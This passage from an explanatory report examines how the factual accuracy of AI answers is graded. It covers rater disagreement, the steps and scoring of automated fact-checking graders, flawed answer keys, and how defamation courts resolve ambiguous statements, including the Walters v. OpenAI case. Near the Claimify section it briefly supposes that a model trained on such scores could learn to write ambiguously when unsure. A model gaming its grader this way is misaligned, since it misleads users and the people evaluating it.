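| Implicature | "Red eared sliders can live in the ocean" | 2 neutral, 4 refutes | −0.30 |
| Unclear reference | "Steve Carell will appear on the office season 9" | 5 supports, 2 refutes | −0.30 |

Negation was also associated with lower agreement (−0.22), while the length of the claim made no clear difference. Together, the features and the other factors tested accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement. The ranking is tentative because one author classified nearly all the pairs. "Vagueness" is also a broad category here, since it includes the Gibraltar claim, in which "can" may mean either "is able to" or "is legally allowed to".

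### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may disagree because they read the claim differently (as with the Gibraltar claim), rely on different evidence (as with the Peerify labels), apply different thresholds (as with the "most states" claim) or make mistakes.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Raters in Glockner and colleagues' study who gave different verdicts also tended to pick different sentences as evidence. Agreement on the choice of sentences, measured by alpha, was 0.26 among all raters of a pair, but 0.57 among those who gave the same verdict. Raters who disagreed may have noticed different sentences and so reached different verdicts, or they may have read the claim differently and so found different sentences relevant. A difference in thresholds can also look like a grader's mistake. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts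 with one annotator's on 102 claims. The model rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

Among well-trained raters, plain mistakes seem to be a smaller problem than ambiguity. Glockner and colleagues found that raters had broken the guidelines in about 3% of the tasks checked, even though error-prone raters were checked more often. In their collection of 14 tests, Seo and colleagues judged 6.7% of the labels wrong and 9.1% of the items ambiguous.

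Raters make more mistakes when they have to find errors in long texts. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections of the answers. On nearly all of these sections, the first raters had disagreed with each other or with an AI judge. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first rater and an expert, the rater had found no error in a section where the expert found one.

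| Cause | Do more raters help? | Does more time help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | They show how people split | Rarely | Specifying the reading, or asking the speaker |
| Different evidence | Yes, if they share what they find | Usually | Giving everyone the same documents |
| Different thresholds | They show how people split | Rarely | A written cut-off |
| Plain error | Yes, if most raters get it right | Usually | A second check aimed at errors |

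The condition in the last row matters. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. But if an error is so well hidden that each rater has only a 30% chance of noticing it, a majority of five will catch it just 16% of the time, which is worse than using one rater. Sending a claim to an expert whenever at least one rater objects would work better, because at least one of the five will notice the error 83% of the time. Cecil and Freedman's procedure was similar, though even their experts had to use judgement. When two experts saw the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

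Further review resolved few of the ambiguous items that Seo and colleagues found. Two annotators examined each of 344 suspect items for about four minutes, and 48% looked potentially ambiguous. The team then rechecked 171 of the items to rule out careless mistakes, and 46% of the 344 were still ambiguous. Better guidelines seem to help more. Revising the NewsBench guidelines raised annotator agreement on source types from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.82, and the guide in FECT doubled kappa, another measure of agreement.

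### One label or the spread of answers?

When raters disagree, most projects take a majority vote or ask a senior person to decide, and record the result as the gold label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) argued influentially against this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, they asked 50 people how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. If the disagreements were only noise, the answers for each pair should cluster around a single value. To test this, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to most of each pair's answers, then checked which better predicted the ten they had held back.

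Most pairs showed a consensus, but for 20% of them the answers split into two groups. For example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something means hitting it forcefully. In a second experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 when they saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that researchers should test a model on how well it predicts the whole spread of human answers.

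Many researchers now agree, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training a model on single labels makes it overconfident about ambiguous cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) provides some evidence that training on the spread of labels has a practical benefit too. It compared two models for detecting arguments with an unstated part. The one trained on the spread of labels found 71% of these arguments, and the one trained on majority labels found 61%. The training methods also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

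The main objection is that the spread of ratings includes mistakes as well as reasonable differences. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task involving sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing action. Raters disagreed even though usually only one answer was correct. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) says that much of the research on disagreement doesn't separate error from acceptable variation. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can also match the spread without making good decisions. An editor who learns that raters would split 60 to 40 still has to decide whether to print the claim.

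Measuring the spread of ratings is also expensive, because two ratings per pair can be too few. Glockner and colleagues estimated that, for the uncertain pairs, two "neutral" ratings would wrongly suggest that everyone was neutral up to 21% of the time.

One compromise is to decide for each task whether to assume one shared truth or several valid interpretations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check on which assumption better fits the raters' behavior. This is useful, but a single task can contain both kinds of claim. It seems better to keep every rater's verdict with a short reason, and to work out a single label only when someone needs one. A 60–40 split can come from two readings, two thresholds or a few careless raters, and the reasons can show which.

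### The highest score a grader can get

Disagreement among raters limits how well any grader can score against them. If a share p of raters give a claim its most common verdict, the best a grader can do is to give that verdict too, and it will then match a randomly chosen rater with probability p. The highest possible score on a test is the average of p over all its claims. Suppose raters agree completely on 70 claims and split 60 to 40 on another 30. The ceiling is

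0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

The highest achievable score for a grader on this test is 88%. Using the majority verdict of three raters as the gold label raises that maximum only to about 89%, because on divided claims the majority of a three-person panel will often hold the view that is less common among raters overall.

In real data, the ceiling on agreement can be much lower. In Glockner and colleagues' data, the best single label for each pair matched 93% of ratings where nobody had expressed doubt, but 67% where somebody had. Language models face the same limit. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on labelling tasks from earlier studies. In the studies where people agreed most, the models matched a human rater about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts that divided people.

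The AI judge in NewsBench matched the settled verdicts on 74% of claims, which looks better given that two of the specialists would have matched each other on about 80%. A specialist would have matched the settled verdict about 90% of the time, but only because their own judgment contributed to it.

Correcting the gold labels can change a test's results even when the graders stay the same. After Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.86, while MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. Some of the rise was inevitable because the team looked for bad labels only where AI verdicts contradicted them. Removing ambiguous items also makes a test less like real use. A grader's score on FECT, for instance, doesn't measure how it handles the 17% of claims that Shin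 and colleagues left out because people couldn't agree on them.

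## How do automated graders score claims, and where do they go wrong?

Most automated graders follow roughly the same sequence of steps. They split a text into claims, restore any context the claims have lost, drop the claims that can't be checked, search for evidence, give each claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score. This design became standard with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, a grader called SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, and another called VeriScore added a step to remove uncheckable claims.

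Errors can enter at every step. Suppose a chatbot writes this paragraph:

> Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 for his work on the photoelectric effect. Many physicists still doubted relativity. It was a shameful oversight. He gave the money to his former wife.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The opening sentence contains two claims, one about the year and one about the reason, so the paragraph contains five in total. But a grader could keep splitting and add "Einstein won a prize" and "Einstein had a former wife". In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out that splitting has no natural end. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York eventually yields "California exists".

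Trivial truths raise the score. If a paragraph has four checkable claims and one is false, 75% are true. If the grader also extracts four trivial truths from the same text, the figure rises to 88%. The number of claims depends heavily on the extraction method. Metropolitansky and Larson extracted 7,420 claims from a collection of Microsoft Copilot answers with VeriScore, and 27,717 from the same answers with a method called DnD. About 11% of DnD's claims didn't follow from the text they came from, compared with 1% of VeriScore's.

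One way to limit the damage is to split sentences less often. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps the links between the people, places and things in a sentence, then checks the sentence whole unless the links form a long chain or fall into separate groups. It had the best average results of the methods the paper compared across five sets of language models.

Splitting also removes claims from their context. Without the words "in 1922", "many physicists still doubted relativity" sounds like a claim about physicists today, and a grader would mark it false. Similarly, if a podcast guest supports government regulation of electric vehicles but the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations", a grader may find that he opposes regulation of something else and mark the claim false.

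To measure how often missing context changes a verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model write a second version of each claim with all the available context, then searched for evidence on both versions. The two verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of these differences probably came from the searches rather than the missing context. Missing context can also produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. A sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies might become "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building designer named Miller would support.

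The grader should then drop "It was a shameful oversight", which is an opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson tested how well several methods identify sentences with checkable claims, using human labels for 6,490 sentences. VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences that contained a checkable claim, so any falsehoods in them would have gone unchecked. SAFE extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that had nothing to check. An opinion extracted as a claim can lower the score simply because no evidence supports it.

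### Finding evidence and judging it

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, describe a grader that rates its confidence in each claim and searches only when that rating is too low. It was right on only 67% of medium-confidence claims, compared with 85% of high-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence ones. They suggest that half-familiar claims lead to broad searches that don't settle the point, while obscure names and technical terms lead to precise ones. Their example is the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize, which is hard to check because the committee awarded him the 1921 prize in 1922, so many pages mention both years.

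A grader's scores also depend on which sources it uses. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects it needed to check. An open web search covers more subjects but also returns poor pages, so the project used a list of 133 websites with quality ratings.

Poor evidence can reduce accuracy more than a weak model does. When Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the documents that several systems had found with documents chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*). On climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with the retrieved evidence than with none. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1, which is old, and newer models search much better.

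Even a fairly small model can judge claims well when it has the evidence. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 verdicts from GPT-5-mini when they checked them against the evidence the model had retrieved. Their agreement doesn't show that the evidence was complete or correct.

The verdict also depends on how strictly the grader reads the claim. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film cost "more than" $456 million after inflation. The grader found sources that put the cost at $456 million and marked the claim false, matching the official label. A reader who only wanted to know whether the film was extraordinarily expensive might have accepted the claim.

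Strict rules about numbers can reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial grader with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In a large test, the rule rejected 107 claims that human raters had marked as supported and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

The available labels can also distort comparisons between graders. *CAAFC* (2026) merges "misleading" and "partially true" into "false" to combine test sets with different scales. Where a test set allows only "true" and "false", a grader that answers "unverifiable" loses the point, even if that is the most sensible answer.

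Leaving unanswered claims out of the calculation makes a grader look more accurate. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims and was right on 73% of the rest, so it got only about 42% of the total right. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, declined only 10% and was right on 63% of the rest, so it got about 56% of the total right.

### Turning verdicts into a score

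FActScore's basic measure is precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports:

precision = supported / (supported + unsupported)

A model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. SAFE's developers therefore added a measure that rewards longer answers. They chose a target number of supported claims, K, and defined:

recall at K = the smaller of (supported / K) and 1

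F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an answer has 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Precision is 18/20 = 0.90, recall is 18/64 = 0.28, and F1 is 0.43. If K were 18, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 0.95.

The term "recall" overstates what is measured, because K is only a target for length. An answer that makes 18 supported claims about trivia scores the same as one that covers the 18 most important facts. An answer with more false claims can also score higher if it has more true ones too. With K at 64, an answer with 64 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones has an F1 of 0.89, twice that of the shorter answer, which has 18 supported claims and only 2 unsupported ones.

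Averaging over claims can also hide how many answers contain an error. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per answer, 4% of its claims are false, and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer contains at least one falsehood is

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56

A developer could truthfully report that 96% of the model's claims are true even though most of its answers contain a falsehood.

Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes the second figure less dramatic. If errors were independent, the rates that NewsBench recorded for Claude Opus 4.7 would imply a falsehood in about 53% of answers. The AI judge found falsehoods in 41%, although differences in answer length may explain part of the gap.

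The grader's own mistakes add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, it will mark at least one claim false in about a third of 20-claim answers that are entirely true.

Counting claims also gives a passing detail as much weight as a central claim. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) instead gives the claims, evidence and individual verdicts back to a language model, which rates the whole statement on a five-point scale from true to false or labels it unverifiable. The model can then give more weight to the most important claims, but it is harder to work out how it reached the final verdict.

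### Declining to choose a reading

Most graders treat every sentence as having one correct reading. Metropolitansky and Larson built a claim extractor, Claimify, that doesn't have to pick one. It first removes the parts of a sentence that can't be checked. It then looks for words whose reference is unclear, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading.

One example in the Claimify paper is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." AI may have advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. Claimify uses a language model to judge whether readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on one reading. If the text says that Company A makes solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, they probably would, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to say that AI has advanced renewable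 energy at Company A and sustainable agriculture at Company B. If the text says only that both companies are environmental pioneers, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it, even from the parts that are clear.

Claimify declined between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences in 396 Copilot answers, depending on the language model behind it. With GPT-4o, 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the source. It was 92% accurate at identifying whether a sentence contained a checkable claim, compared with 82% for the next best method. It had a macro F1 of 84% for including the checkable parts of a sentence and leaving out the rest, compared with 63% for the runner-up.

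Removing the ambiguity step lowered that last score from 84% to 76%, but didn't significantly affect how often missing context changed a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so it may skip the wrong sentences.

Claimify also misses some important kinds of ambiguity. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" gives no dates, but it usually passes because no word in it has two meanings. Metropolitansky and Larson explain that rejecting every undated claim would leave too little to check. Yet in the study by Glockner and colleagues, vague words and missing times or places were associated with the largest drops in agreement, ahead of unclear references.

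Declining to grade ambiguous sentences could also create a bad incentive. A model trained on scores that ignore these sentences might learn to be ambiguous whenever it is unsure of the facts. Reporting the share of sentences the grader declined beside the score would make this easier to notice.

### When the answer key is wrong

A grader's measured accuracy depends on the labels in the test set, so the ranking of graders changed when Seo and colleagues cleaned up their test set. About 16% of their items were ambiguous or mislabelled, but they warn against applying that figure to the original tests because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample first.

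The clean-up mostly changed the "unsupported" labels. The number of items labelled "unsupported" fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled "supported" rose from 872 to 897. In a test based on summaries of CNN news stories, the number labelled "unsupported" fell from 47 to 21.

Automated graders seem to be less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. When they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. One clear passage can be enough to support a claim, but a grader may reject a claim because the search failed, the source used different words or the grader read too strictly.

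*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a grading procedure that divides the work among code, a language model and people. Code settles mechanical questions, such as whether a quotation appears on the cited page. The language model can then pass an answer if the model supports its finding with an exact quotation, but it can't fail one. Only people can fail an answer on a question that requires judgement. The procedure takes a lot of work, since the researchers graded 4,108 answers by hand.

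Cao and colleagues reviewed all 166 cases in which their grader, running on an OpenAI model, disagreed with the labels of three test sets.

| Disagreement | Cases | Grader right | Label right | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "false", grader "true" | 122 | 54.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| Label "true", grader "false" | 44 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% |

The reviewers had built the grader and could see the evidence it had collected, which may have swayed them. But in a blind review of another grader, experts sided against the original label even more often, in 28 of 30 disputed cases (*DeepFact* (2026)). Neither review covers claims on which the grader and the label agree, and the grader and the label could both be wrong about those.

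It also isn't always clear whether a label is wrong or the claim is ambiguous. Cao and colleagues list "In 1980, Justice William O. Douglas was still alive" as a true claim wrongly labeled false, because Douglas didn't die until January of that year. But someone who took "in 1980" to mean the whole year could defend the original label.

### How good are the best graders of 2026?

The main public test for graders that check claims against a supplied document is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the supported claims a grader approves and the unsupported claims it rejects. A grader that approved every claim would score 50%.

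By mid-November 2026, the five best systems on the public leaderboard scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report that it scored 79.5%, plus or minus about one point, so it is tied with the leaders. All of these systems scored only about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions with AI-written answers.

GauntletScore combines three AI models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers, and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it had about the same overall score as two of its readers did alone, but the three made different mistakes.

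| Grader | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A, a fast specialised model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader C, a general frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

A newspaper that wants to catch as many errors as possible might prefer Reader C, while an editor with little time to check false alarms might prefer Reader A.

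Graders score below 100% partly because the labels are flawed. If the labels were as flawed as those in the sample that Seo and colleagues examined, a grader that judged every clear claim correctly and matched half the labels on ambiguous claims would agree with only about 89% of the labels. The best graders still score well below 89%.

A grader that is 80% accurate can also greatly overstate a text's error rate when few of its claims are false. Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are false and GauntletScore performs as it did on the sample. It would catch 31 of the false claims and wrongly reject 168 of the true ones. Only about 16% of its rejections would be correct, and the text would appear to be 20% false instead of 4%.

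A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this. If r is the share of all claims that the grader rejects, c the share of false claims it catches and f the share of true claims it wrongly rejects, then

true error rate = (r − f) / (c − f) = (0.199 − 0.175) / (0.775 − 0.175) = 0.04

However, the correction is sensitive to the value of f. If f were 0.16, the same calculation would give about 6%. Claims in ordinary text are also usually easier than those in a test, so a developer needs to measure the error rates on the kind of text the grader will score.

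Graders that have to find their own evidence are worse at catching errors. The best system Zheng and colleagues tested was their own EAVer, a small model trained on examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after being given the correct labels. Its macro F1 was 73% on one test and 74% on another, but it still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims on the first and 36% on the second. Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, accepted 69% and 42%. Zheng and colleagues didn't give any of the strongest general models a search tool, so a grader that used one of those models with search could probably do better.

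### What better models can fix

Many of these failures should become rarer as models improve. A better model can keep track of what "he" and "the money" refer to, search for the right thing, and notice the one sentence in a long document that contradicts a claim. Clearer instructions also help. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the instructions, nearly every model they tested improved, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, rose from a macro F1 of 85% to 89% on the cleaned test.

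A better model can't recover information that the speaker never gave. The claim about California's unemployment rate has no date, and no search can reveal which one the writer meant. The claim that Mexico has "significant" Protestant populations, another of Cao and colleagues' disputed cases, depends on whether about 12% counts as significant. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85% of clear items but only 69% of ambiguous ones. Newer models might agree more often, but only because they had settled on the same reading, which might not be the one most of the audience would choose.

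A good search will show that Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922. The claim that he "won the Nobel Prize in 1922" is therefore true only if the year means when he received the prize rather than the year the prize was for. A grader that must give one verdict needs a rule for choosing between these readings.

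## How do courts decide what an ambiguous statement means?

Courts often have to choose between readings of a statement. The most detailed rules for doing so come from defamation law, which protects people and businesses from false statements that damage their reputations (libel is defamation in writing). A court can't test whether a statement is true until it knows what the statement means, so it usually decides the meaning first, then whether the words state a fact or an opinion, and finally whether they are true.

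### From meaning to truth

Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), followed this order in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. It first asked how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand the statement, considering its wording, the surrounding text and any circumstances readers could see. It ignored what the speaker intended and how the offended party understood the words.

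The court then separated facts from opinions by asking whether evidence could settle the point. One overview described a publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to other companies. The alleged link was a claim of fact. "Known for dubious business practices" mixed fact with judgement, and the court treated it as an opinion. German courts weigh an opinion against the harm it does. This opinion rested mainly on the alleged link, which the court found to be false, so it prohibited both statements.

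In the US, too, calling a statement "opinion" does not by itself exempt it from defamation law. The Supreme Court decided this in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), where a sports columnist had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath. Adding "I think" to "he is a liar" makes little difference, because listeners will still assume that the speaker knows of some lie. But the Constitution protects comments on public matters that nobody could prove false, and exaggerations that no reasonable person would take as fact.

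When a court reaches the question of truth, it doesn't require every detail to be right. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), a case about altered quotations, the US Supreme Court applied the test of substantial truth, under which an inaccuracy matters only if it makes the statement more damaging in the reader's mind than the truth would have been. A newspaper report that a man stole £5,200 is substantially true if he stole £5,000, but not if he borrowed the money with permission. The test gives courts a principled threshold for damaging claims, but it is less useful for a claim like the one about "most states" and the Security Council, which doesn't damage any particular person.

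English courts also sort accusations into three levels, often named after Chase v News Group Newspapers (2002):

1. The person is guilty.
2. There are reasonable grounds to suspect the person.
3. There are grounds to investigate the person.

The level determines what a defendant has to prove. If a newspaper can show that the police had good reason to suspect a banker of fraud, but not that he committed it, the newspaper has a defence if its article meant the second level but not the first.

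### One meaning for every reader

Under English libel law, a statement has only one meaning. In Slim v Daily Telegraph (1968), Lord Justice Diplock admitted that this is a fiction. When millions of people read an ambiguous sentence in a newspaper, they will not all understand it the same way, but the court still has to decide on the single meaning that reasonable readers should collectively have understood.

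The judge finds that meaning by imagining a reader. The UK Supreme Court's *Stocker v Stocker* (2019) quotes the standard description of this reader from an earlier case, *Jeynes v News Magazines*. He is neither naive nor unduly suspicious, reads between the lines more readily than a lawyer would, and isn't eager for scandal. He reads the whole article and is typical of the publication's audience. *Koutsogiannis v Random House* (2019), which gives a longer list of principles, bars any evidence beyond the publication itself, so neither side can submit a survey of real readers.

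The Stocker case shows how much this choice can matter. In 2012 Nicola Stocker told her former husband's new partner on Facebook that he had "tried to strangle" her. He sued for libel, arguing that the words accused him of trying to kill her. She argued that they meant he had gripped her neck violently enough to make her fear for her life.

Before hearing any argument about the meaning, the trial judge looked up "strangle" in the Oxford English Dictionary and found two definitions: to kill by squeezing the throat, and to constrict the throat painfully. He reasoned that if she had written "he strangled me", readers would have chosen the second, since she was alive. But she wrote "tried", and the judge assumed that people only "try" to do what they fail to do. The police had found marks on her neck, so her husband had succeeded in constricting it. The judge concluded that she must have meant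 that he tried to kill her. He didn't believe that her husband had tried to do that, so her defence of truth failed. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

The Supreme Court reversed it unanimously. Lord Kerr pointed out that the judge's method made "he tried to strangle me" a worse accusation than "he strangled me". The judge also misread "tried", since someone who says "I tried to regain my breath" doesn't mean they failed. The deeper mistake was to define one word in isolation and then fit the rest of the sentence around it. People scroll through Facebook quickly and take away an impression. Readers who knew Mrs Stocker was alive would have understood that her husband had grabbed her by the throat.

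She had a good defence on that meaning. The police had seen red marks on her neck two hours after the incident, and Mr Stocker didn't dispute that he had made threats and breached a court order to leave her alone. Under the Defamation Act 1952, she didn't have to prove every charge if the unproved ones didn't materially harm his reputation further.

Lord Kerr's reading is much more natural than the trial judge's, and his warning applies equally to an automated grader that analyses a sentence word by word. But he called his reading "inescapable" even though two lower courts had not adopted it, and he relied on his own and other judges' sense of how people read social media.

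### Judges, juries and the Stolpe rule

In England a judge now nearly always decides the meaning alone, because Parliament abolished the right to a jury in defamation cases in 2013. In American courts the judge still decides only whether the words can reasonably bear the damaging meaning. If they can, the jury decides whether the people who read or heard them understood them that way. An ambiguous statement can therefore reach the jury even if the judge would have chosen the harmless reading.

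German courts apply different rules to past and future statements. The Federal Constitutional Court decided the leading case in 2005, after a politician said on television that another politician, Manfred Stolpe, had served the East German secret police for more than twenty years. This could mean that Stolpe knowingly worked for the secret police, or something less incriminating.

If a claimant wants damages for a past statement, the court must give sound reasons for ruling out the harmless readings before it can rely on the damaging one. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of having to pay for a meaning they never intended. An injunction only governs future statements, and the speaker can easily make their meaning clear. The court can therefore prohibit the statement if any damaging reading is reasonably plausible, unless the speaker clarifies it.

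### One sentence in three legal systems

Suppose a club newsletter prints this sentence:

> The treasurer took £5,000 from the club's account.

In fact, the treasurer withdrew the money to repair the roof, with the committee's approval. Sixty percent of readers think he stole it, and 40 percent think he made an ordinary withdrawal. Assume both readings are reasonable and he can establish everything else he needs for his claim.

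| Legal rule | 60% read it as theft | 40% read it as theft |
|---|---|---|
| English libel | Probably false, so he wins | Probably true, so he loses |
| US defamation | The jury decides | The jury decides |
| Germany, damages | He loses, unless the court can rule out the harmless reading | The same |
| Germany, injunction | The club must clarify the sentence or stop using it | The same |

The English results are only probable because the judge doesn't count readers and may misjudge what most of them think. An American jury wouldn't normally see these percentages either, but it would hear from the newsletter's readers if the parties called them as witnesses.

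Germany is the only one of the three where the verdict depends on what the treasurer asks for. A grader could make a similar distinction. A developer checking a chatbot's answer before release can still change it, so one plausible false reading is a good reason to rewrite the sentence. It is a weaker reason to mark the sentence false when scoring answers users have already seen.

The weighted average that Evans and colleagues propose would give the sentence 0.4 in the first column and 0.6 in the second. These scores describe the audience better than any of the legal verdicts do.

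### Is it fair to pick one meaning?

The best evidence against the single meaning rule comes from a dispute over Asda's food labels. The supermarket sold products labelled "No hidden nasties", with a line such as "No artificial colours or flavours and no aspartame". Ajinomoto, one of the main producers of the sweetener aspartame, sued. The trial judge found that a substantial number of shoppers would take the label to mean that aspartame might be unhealthy, and that a substantial number would take it to mean only that the food was for people who preferred to avoid aspartame. He thought he had to pick one meaning, picked the harmless one, and so ruled against Ajinomoto.

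In *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda Stores* (2010), the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. Ajinomoto had sued for malicious falsehood, a claim related to libel in which the claimant must prove that the statement was false and malicious. The judges couldn't change the rule for libel, but they refused to extend it to malicious falsehood. Lord Justice Sedley called the rule "anomalous, frequently otiose and, where not otiose, unjust". Lord Justice Rimer doubted that any modern court would invent it.

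Either side can benefit from the injustice. Suppose the treasurer would deserve £10,000 if every reader thought he was a thief, but only 60% did and the other 40% thought no worse of him. A court will award the full £10,000 if it picks the theft reading and nothing if it picks the harmless one. If it could consider both readings, it might award something like £6,000. Sedley made the same point without the numbers, arguing that judges can measure the damage more realistically when they don't have to pretend that everyone read the words the same way.

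The rule also comes in large part from the history of juries. In theory, jurors had to be unanimous, and the damages depended on how bad the meaning was, so they had to agree on one meaning. English judges kept the rule after they took over deciding what the words meant.

Asda's barrister, Andrew Caldecott, gave a better defence of the single-meaning rule than tradition. He argued that it falls between a test based on the author's intention, which would favour defendants because they could claim to have meant something innocent, and a test that counted every reasonable meaning, which would favour claimants because they would need to find only one bad one. He also asked how writers could know what they were free to say if they had to anticipate every reading, and why a minority of shoppers should decide what the majority may read.

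Other judges have defended the rule as practical. Lord Nicholls called it artificial but "fair and workable". Lord Neuberger noted that courts also settle on one meaning for contracts and statutes. Lord Kerr doubted that comparison in Stocker. I think he was right, because a contract has to give its parties one set of obligations, while readers of the same newspaper article can come away with different beliefs.

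Caldecott's point about writers is the hardest to answer, because the threat of a lawsuit can silence people who have done nothing wrong. The point applies less to grading, because a speaker doesn't have to pay damages when a statement scores low on one reading.

### Rules that favour one side

Courts can use a rule that decides in advance who loses if the words remain unclear. In contract cases, they often read a doubtful clause against the party that wrote it. For example, they may read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer could have drafted it more clearly and the customer usually had no say in the wording. Courts generally use this rule only as a last resort, when the rest of the contract and its purpose don't settle the meaning.

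If real doubt remains about whether a criminal statute covers what someone did, courts tend to choose the narrower reading, which favours the accused. One reason is that people should be able to tell in advance what the law punishes.

English libel law once had a rule of this kind too. By the early 17th century, judges who wanted to discourage lawsuits were giving words the least offensive meaning they could reasonably bear. Under that rule, the treasurer would lose no matter how many readers thought he was a thief. After the Restoration of 1660, the courts began giving words their ordinary meaning instead.

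NewsBench similarly required its raters to mark ambiguous claims true. That protects the speaker, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid false accusations of error. The contract rule seems more suitable for advertising. The company that called its supplement "clinically tested" chose those words, probably with care, and could have stated what the trial found.

### How do readers take a chatbot's words?

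Courts now face a new version of the question about fact and opinion in cases involving chatbots. Even when a chatbot's statement is clear and false, the developer can argue that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, because everyone knows that chatbots make things up.

OpenAI won with that argument in Georgia in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and under Georgia law he had to show that a reader could reasonably take the words to describe actual facts about him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

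Judge Tracie Cason ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's accusation as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that chatbots invent things. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also knew that his version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT had at first told him it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

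Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters had compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a warning that applies to every answer doesn't tell the user which answers are wrong. Riehl's checking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people check a claim when they think it might be true, not when they take it for fiction.

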